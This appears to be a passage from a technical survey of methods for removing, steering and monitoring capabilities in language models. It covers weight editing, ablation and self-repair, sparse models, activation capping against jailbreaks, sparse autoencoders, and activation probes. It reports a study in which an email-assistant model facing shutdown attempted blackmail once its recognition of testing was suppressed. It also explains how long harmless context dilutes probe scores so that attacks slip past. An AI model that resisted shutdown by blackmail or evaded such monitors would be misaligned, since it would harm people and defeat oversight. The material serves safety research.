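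The method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in some direction. A small change to certain weights can spoil the recitation of a memorized passage, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in a few directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so the loss averaged over many texts is nearly flat in all of them. The average loss remains curved in directions that most texts use. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove recitation and spare the processing that most texts share.

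To estimate the curvature, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W they recorded the activations entering it and the gradients at its output, and computed how each set varies together. The main directions of variation, vⱼ for the activations and uᵢ for the gradients, split W into pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature of a piece is roughly λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strongly the gradients and activations vary along the two directions. The researchers kept the most curved pieces, which together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They edited two MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B.

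After the edit, the model recited 3.4 per cent of the test passages exactly, down from 99.9 per cent. On a separate set of historical quotations, recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent, while a rival method trained on examples of memorized text left it at 60.0 per cent. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, about the same as with the rival method. The edit itself needed no examples of memorized text, although the researchers used some to choose the layers.

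Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was surprisingly specific. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26 per cent. A general loss of ability would have lowered both. The model also generally lost more accuracy on rarer kinds of facts. Its accuracy at naming who runs a given company dropped by 78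 per cent of its original value, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the arithmetic result. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with directions that few other texts use. The edit selects directions by how widely the model uses them, so it can remove rarely used skills along with memorized text. A developer who used it to remove rare facts about virology would also remove rare facts about other subjects.

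### When later layers make up the difference

Researchers noticed the opposite failure when two measures of an attention head's importance disagreed. Both measures use the logit, the raw score that a language model gives each possible next token before it produces probabilities. The head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with all other components held at their usual values. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the head and let every later layer recompute.

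Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example. A head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, so removing it ought to lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

*The Hydra Effect* had measured this in 2023 on a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. When the researchers ablated a whole attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. For layers in the middle of the network, these and other later changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. An earlier explanation was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But the DeepMind model was trained without dropout, so the effect does not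 require it.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads too, on ordinary text and in several families of models. The repair was erratic even for the same head, with almost none on some tokens and so much on others that the correct token's logit rose.

At least three things can produce these numbers, and only the first involves a backup head that does the removed head's job. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early layer may write a signal into the residual stream marking a task as needed, and that the first head capable of the task performs it and marks it as done. If a researcher removes that head, the task stays marked as needed, so a later head can perform it. They call this speculative and note that some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated pattern, do not seem to have backups.

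The second mechanism is the loss of a correction. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair under the formula, even though no other component now performs the first one's function.

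The third is pure arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Say that the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes the rescaling 2 per cent stronger:

change in logit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

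The formula gives a self-repair of 0.29, although no later head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. This effect can be especially strong with zero ablation, which is another reason to use that method with caution.

A capability may survive silencing if a backup gives the network a second route to the same answer. If silencing instead removes a correction, the component's net contribution was always smaller than its direct effect suggested.

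### Corrections between neighbouring layers

Several later models show a related pattern without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2 and sometimes reached −0.4. For two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the number in Llama 3.1 8B, it would almost never be as low as −0.1. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

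In Llama 3.1 8B, the second layer completely cancelled some of the strongest directions in the first layer's output and reinforced others by about half. The researchers suspect that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this idea directly.

Patrawala and colleagues tested how the second layer reacts when the first layer's output changes. Doubling that output made the second layer oppose it more. When they removed it, the cosine turned positive, most strongly in the early layers, meaning that the second layer supplied some of what was missing. This fits the earlier findings on self-repair. They caution that deleting a layer's whole output puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation may have a different cause from the corrections the network normally makes.

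### What a null result leaves open

A simple case from *The Hydra Effect* shows why an ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. One component passes on a signal u, and a second adds something of its own to produce the output. If the second always subtracts whatever the first sends, the output is 0 with or without the first. If the second instead supplies u whenever the first doesn't, the output is u with or without the first. In both cases, ablating the first component has zero total effect even though it carried the signal, which is the same result as ablating an idle component.

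A search that ablates one head at a time can also miss backups. Suppose head A adds 2 to a logit, and head B adds 2 only when A is missing. Ablating either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, but ablating both lowers it by 2. A search that ablates random groups of heads may switch off both, but its regression assumes that the effects of separate heads roughly add up, which they don't here.

A researcher can look for hidden repair by measuring every later component's direct effect before and after the ablation. A component whose effect grows is a candidate backup, and the researcher can then ablate it too. Even this may not switch the behaviour off reliably. Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons compensating for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, changed from text to text. No neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

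The choice of test can also hide an effect. Heads tend to have large direct effects on only a small share of tokens, so averaging over ordinary text dilutes those effects. Rushing and Nanda therefore concentrated on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. A head that matters only for virology could appear to have no effect on any test that contains little virology.

Ablation can still be useful for finding components. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so Rushing and Nanda expect the most important ones to stand out anyway. Errors are more likely for components near the cut-off and in claims about exactly how much a component contributes. A large drop is good evidence that the intact network relies on a component, but the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that it does not.

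### Training networks with fewer connections

If shared and duplicated connections cause much of the trouble, a network with fewer connections might have less of it. OpenAI researchers tested part of this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

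They then took 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a fixed level of performance with everything outside it mean-ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same training loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 edges (non-zero weights between them). One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another encodes whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

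The model could still do each task when only the circuit was kept, but ablating the circuit alone severely impaired its performance. So nothing outside the circuit could fully take over for these tasks. There was still some redundancy in the model that counts nested brackets, and the researchers removed a few redundant components by hand when analysing it, scaling up others to compensate.

It is less clear how much ablating a circuit harms the model's other abilities. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Ablating those components would cut the other 32 too. Gao and colleagues also found that only some nodes kept a single meaning across all the training data. Their ablation test measured performance on the task, so a developer would still need to measure what else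 the model lost.

Sparsity also makes a model less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better, but the researchers could not scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

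Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the models before every attention module and MLP. Training rewarded the sparse model when running part of the computation in each network gave the same predictions as the dense model alone. If the translation were accurate enough, researchers could find a circuit in the sparse model and act on its counterpart in the dense one. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary.

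A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. In sparse models, the researchers could individually explain the roles of a substantial share of the non-zero weights. The same was not true of the dense comparison models.

An older approach aims to make a network's connections fall into groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treated small image classifiers as graphs and divided their neurons into clusters with weak links between them. After pruning, the trained networks often divided more cleanly than any of 320 random shufflings of their weights, but they were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) rewarded such clusters during training, which produced more of them with little loss of accuracy. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural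 Modules* (2025) penalized long connections in networks that learn by trial and error, and looked for modules in the result.

Even a densely connected cluster can support more than one capability, and one capability can depend on several clusters. A cluster is therefore only a candidate for ablation and has to pass the same checks as a head or a set of weights.

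## Limiting features and directions while the model runs

A developer who wants to suppress a capability but cannot find a clean set of weights to delete can edit the activations instead. A few lines of code change the residual stream at chosen layers each time the model processes a token. The developer can apply the edit for one user and not for another, change its strength between requests, or remove it immediately. The capability stays in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can leave out this code and regain the capability without retraining.

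### Removing, steering and capping

The reading of an activation vector x along a direction u of length 1 is the dot product x·u, which measures how strongly x points along u. For x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

Projection removes the direction completely:

x′ = x − (x·u)u = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The reading is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the part of x at right angles to u is unchanged. Features whose directions overlap with u lose part of their length, as in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions.

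Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, negative to suppress the feature and positive to strengthen it:

x′ = x + αu

With α = −3, x becomes (0.2, −1.4) and its reading falls from 2 to −1. Steering makes the same change whether or not the feature is present, so a reading of 3 would become 0, but a reading of 0 would become −3, which the model may never produce by itself.

Capping acts only on readings beyond a limit τ:

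x′ = x − max(x·u − τ, 0)u

With τ = 1.5, x becomes (1.7, 0.6), which has a reading of exactly 1.5. An activation with a reading of 1.2 passes through unchanged. Replacing max with min turns the ceiling into a floor, and a floor of 3 would change x to (2.6, 1.8).

Projection, like zero ablation of a head, can force a reading far from its normal value. A cap can avoid this if the developer sets τ from the readings on ordinary text. But a cap leaves the feature's normal activity in place, so it is better for limiting a trait than for removing a skill.

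### Subtracting averages to find a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations on texts that have some property, average them on texts that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length of 5 gives the u used above. The result includes everything that differed between the two groups, so if the angry texts are also shorter, the "anger" direction will partly encode length.

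Anthropic researchers used this method in 2025 to find persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It automatically collects activations for two contrasting groups and takes the difference of their means. Adding a negative multiple of the vector suppresses the trait without retraining, which the textbook suggests as a possible remedy when fine-tuning has changed a model's character in unwanted ways. Later researchers extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found they could combine them by adding and subtracting.

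### A floor under the assistant's character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same subtraction to a model's character as a whole. Chat models normally answer as a helpful AI assistant, but users can talk them into playing other characters, some of which go along with harmful requests. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer fully adopted the role. The axis is then

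assistant axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation over the fully played roles

Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as an economist, its answers normally still described it as a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. They also ran 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, each pairing a harmful character with a harmful question. These drew harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant end reduced the rate significantly, usually because the model gave a harmless answer rather than a refusal.

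Constant steering alters every reply, including those that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore set a minimum value for the model's activation along the assistant direction, so that the edit acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant persona. Capping a single layer in this way was not enough to be useful. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all at middle to late depths.

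With these floors, the rate of harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent. The models' combined performance on four tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall. This is a good result on the first two of the four checks, but a 60 per cent cut from those starting rates would still leave roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the jailbreaks working. The researchers also compared settings by the sum of the changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another, and they picked the setting that did best.

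The floor is also meant for conversations that go wrong without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this behavior.

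*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that Qwen's thresholds, calibrated in English, do not transfer to other languages. It compares the model's average default reading in each language with the English floor. If a language's average is below that floor, the cap would alter normal replies in that language.

### Sparse autoencoders

Subtracting averages works only if the researcher already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find a model's features without labelled examples. It assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger stock, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. In its standard form, it computes

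f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where f lists the strengths of the features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those strengths. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of W_d is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so a researcher can suppress feature i by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from x.

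The penalty also shrinks the strengths it keeps. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of 2, and λ is 0.4. The loss (2 − f)² + 0.4f is smallest at f = 1.8, so subtracting the measured feature would leave a tenth of the true feature behind. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a modified design to reduce such side effects of the L1 penalty.

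By 2025, some researchers seriously doubted whether autoencoders were worth using. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from those used in training. Autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less computation, and the team gave its basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple baselines, even under difficult conditions chosen because the features might help there. Autoencoders had looked promising for some uses, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* adds that a low reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

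*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. An autoencoder trained on a real model could therefore easily miss the feature a developer wants to suppress.

Most of this evidence is about reading features, and a method that is mediocre for detection might still be good for intervention. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists some earlier successes. Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to find and remove a bias in classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues ablated features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and this worked better than the baselines when they had few labelled examples. However, each success is a single case, and some were compared against stronger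 methods than others.

On this evidence, a developer with labelled examples of the target should start with a difference of means or a probe. The case for autoencoders is stronger when labels are scarce or when nobody yet knows which feature to look for.

### Suppressing words the model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. For each layer l, they measured how a small change in the residual stream h(l) at one position affects the final residual stream at that position and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

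J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(l, t), for positions t′ ≥ t

Combining J(l) with the matrix that turns the final stream into word scores gives one direction per vocabulary token. Because J(l) is an average, these directions reflect the words the model tends to produce across many contexts rather than in a single one. Only about 25 of them are active at any moment in the layers where the method works. The researchers use the name "J-space" for what the directions can jointly express, and compare it with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available across the brain.

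The J-space also carries ideas that the model uses without stating them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the unstated idea produced the answer that fit the new idea in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

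In another experiment, the researchers computed concept vectors by subtracting averages and split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item and name it, then tried to use each part to replace that item with another. With both parts scaled to the same size, the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the remainder. A direction found by subtracting averages can therefore identify a concept correctly and still consist mostly of material that has little effect on what the model reports.

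The remainder had that small effect because later layers wrote the concept back into the J-space, which resembles self-repair. The effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space readings at their original values in every layer. A developer who suppresses a concept at one layer may therefore have to suppress it in later layers too.

### What survived without the workspace

To suppress the whole J-space, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active word directions at each position and projected them out across a band of layers. They spared words among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that the edit would not simply block the answer. The heavier settings covered a different range of layers from the lighter ones. They then gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks:

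| Effect of suppression | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near normal, even at the heaviest setting | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU); odd one out; finding an answer in a supplied text; classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Scores well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions; trivia from memory; analogies; summaries; translation; decoding a simple cipher; writing sonnets |
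| Damage depended on how the model answered | School mathematics (GSM8K) held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

The heaviest setting reduced accuracy on a set of two-step questions almost to zero. But the model still wrote fluently, and its predictions at most positions in ordinary text changed much less than on those questions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is necessary for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing. A more targeted experiment supports this, in which they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

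The fourteen tasks are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because the tasks that held up also differ from the others in the form of the answer. The model chooses between options or copies from a text in the five tasks where its scores held up, but has to produce the answer itself in the seven where they fell most. Trivia questions need no more reasoning than many MMLU questions, but they come without options, and only the trivia score collapsed. Some of the damage may therefore come from the model losing its ability to produce words, which sparing the ten most likely next tokens would only partly prevent.

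The mathematics result implies that suppressing a model's internal reasoning may not suppress the capability if the model can write down its intermediate steps, because it then depends less on holding them internally.

Suppressing a concept can make a model more likely to mention it. In another experiment, the model read a sentence that hinted at a country and then had to name a different one. Projecting out the hinted country's direction in the early part of the J-space layers made the model name that country by mistake about five times as often, but left its ability to name the country when asked largely intact. In the later layers, the same projection made the country's name less likely in both tasks. The early layers apparently use the direction to identify which country to avoid.

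### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Models sometimes recognise that a situation is a test, which makes it hard to tell whether they would behave as well outside one. Suppressing that recognition is one way to check. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. They collected words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" that appeared among the strongest J-space readings on six versions of the scenario, then ran each version 30 times with those words' directions projected out.

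The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The intact model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and the altered model did so in 13, or 7 per cent. In most of its other runs, the altered model still declined, but because blackmail was wrong rather than because it had noticed a test.

So recognising the test accounted for some of the good behaviour, but not most of it. The study compares the altered model only with the intact one, so it doesn't show how much blackmail an equally large ablation of unrelated words would produce. The list also includes words such as "experiment" and "mock", so the edit may have made the model less sceptical in general. Even so, a developer who tested only the intact model would have recorded no blackmail.

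The same study includes a better-controlled case of an edit undoing good behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for them. This training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit to having faked a software bug, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Projecting out 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but left the model without this training at 0.25. The damage depended on what training had added, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

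### Choosing the strength

The same multiple of a direction can be a small change at one layer and a huge one at another, because activations differ in size between layers. Lu and colleagues therefore set steering strengths relative to the average length of the activations at the chosen layer. For caps, they set τ to the 1st, 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of readings over 912,000 recorded answers, and also tried several ranges of layers. They measured harmful answers and benchmark scores at each setting, then looked for settings that no other setting beat on both. The 25th percentile, which is close to the assistant's average reading, worked best.

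An edit that is too weak can make a direction that matters seem irrelevant. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another, the answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit.

The first sign that an edit is too strong is usually in the model's text. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose when steered far from the assistant end. Suppressing more of the J-space, or suppressing it in later layers, tended to make Sonnet's answers incoherent. In one experiment on how models describe experiences, Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before the edit had any effect on the behaviour under study, so no edit strength was useful for that model.

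Benchmarks help reveal this damage only if they require the model to write, and counting harmful answers alone will not reveal it. A developer who tuned the J-space edit on MMLU alone would have seen no reason to stop, even at the setting that most harmed translation and summaries.

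## Monitoring a model's internal activity

Unlike steering and capping, monitoring doesn't change a model's activations, so it cannot damage other capabilities unless someone acts on the alarms. It also adds little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B with a separate classifier built from the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and the classifier needs about 8 billion.

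### Collecting examples and training the probe

Training a monitor for virology requires examples that should raise an alarm (positives) and examples that should not (negatives). Positives are often scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. They measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 1 to 10 positives, training on hundreds of negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05, but with 50 to 150 positives the extra negatives made almost no difference.

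Doubling the positive examples with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Multiplying them by ten or twenty this way made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so a handful of examples may not be enough to train a probe for subtler misbehaviour.

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training examples. If only the positive examples mention viruses, the probe learns to detect mentions of viruses and flags school biology too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore trained on "hard negatives", harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Training on such examples may not be enough. *Linear Probes Transfer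 from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained on prompts where alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless requests. At their default threshold, these probes still flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts in a second collection, which were written to sound harmful.

The developer also has to choose which layers to read, and nobody knows in advance which one represents a property best. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer from the middle of the network. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector, and their probe performed worse with fewer layers.

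For an activation vector x, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

The function σ converts the score w·x + b into a probability p, with a score of 0 becoming 0.5. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative examples. The vector w is a direction, like those used for steering. A probe can read sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations.

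### From token scores to one score

The probe scores every token, but the operator needs one decision for the whole request. The linear mean probe averages over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. In the version that Kramár and colleagues used, a small MLP first turns each activation xⱼ into a vector yⱼ, and several heads h then each compute a weighted average:

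f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

For each head, vₕ·yⱼ is the token's score, and exp(qₕ·yⱼ) sets how much that score counts. Training learns both qₕ and vₕ.

The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, keeps only the highest score in each head:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Suppose that an input contains one harmful token with a score of 10, that every other token scores −1, and that the operator raises an alarm above 0. Suppose also that the attention probe has one head, which gives the harmful token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of any other. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (10 − 999)/1000 = −0.99, and the attention probe gives (148 × 10 − 999)/(148 + 999) = 0.42. The results for three lengths are:

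| Tokens in the input | Linear mean | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 9.71 | 10 |
| 1,000 | −0.99 | 0.42 | 10 |
| 100,000 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 10 |

Averaging over tokens hides a harmful token once there is enough harmless text around it. With attention, this takes more harmless text, but it still happens because the harmless tokens' small weights eventually add up to more than the harmful token's large one.

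Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as the input gets longer. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a spuriously high score, independently of the others, an input of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time, and an input of 900,000 tokens would almost always cause one. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues computed an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and took the highest average. Text outside a window cannot dilute its average, and an isolated high score usually affects the result less than it would affect a simple maximum.

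A monitor that runs while the model is still writing has to score every token, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin identically and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 on the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training error at each position by the probe's current harmfulness score there. With this weighting, low scores early in a harmful exchange add little to the total error, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. Each change made the probe harder to get past, and the two together worked best.

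Ordinary use can also make a probe less reliable, especially one that reads a single position. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that typing errors change the activations sharply at the affected token, but the effect fades within a handful of tokens, so reading slightly later fixes the problem. Differences in hardware settings matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. Only 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed when the text was identical, compared with 12.9 per cent when rounding differences had led the model to write different text.

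Changing what the model is doing while a probe reads its activity can also help the probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that adding an instruction to classify the request helped probes detect malicious inputs on benchmarks they had not been trained on. Even an instruction with an empty criterion improved the ranking of requests, and naming the real criterion reduced misses at low false-alarm rates.

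### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described how they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers ask similar questions.

The researchers trained the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds using only short requests. They tested the probes on both kinds, as well as on long inputs, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, threshold-setting and test sets. The long inputs surrounded a request with entire code repositories, and the harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

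To compare classifiers, the researchers combined the error rates into a weighted average. A false alarm rate on everyday requests had a weight of 50, a rate of missed attacks 5, and a false alarm rate on harmless security questions 2. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
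| Linear mean probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The first three rows match the arithmetic of the invented example. The linear mean probe missed almost every long attack but only 13.7 per cent of short ones. MultiMax caught the long attacks but flagged many harmless long inputs. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe did almost as well after training only on short inputs.

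The probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. For each design, the researchers trained probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation set. This selection typically lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 points, while moving from the linear mean probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It independently produced a design similar to MultiMax, and its best probe had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent.

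In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the language models Flash and Pro had lower weighted errors, at 2.04 and 2.21 per cent, than any probe. These results do not support the researchers' claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. Their other description, that the best probes are comparable to these models, is fairer given the wide error bars. The probes were clearly cheaper to run, by a factor of more than 10,000.

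A cascade combines the two. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at most τ₁, accept the request
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the language model to decide
- if the score is at least τ₂, raise an alarm

The cascade consulted Flash on about 8 per cent of requests and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its running cost. The exact gain is uncertain because the error bars mostly overlap and the researchers chose the best settings on the test data.

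These findings informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", meaning attacks that someone adjusts to get past the defence. They cite recent work arguing that preventing such attacks is extremely hard and may be impossible. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced each of the rewritten attacks in the table in a single try, so they were not very adaptive, but the windowed probe still missed more than 40 per cent of them.

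### Thresholds when harm is rare

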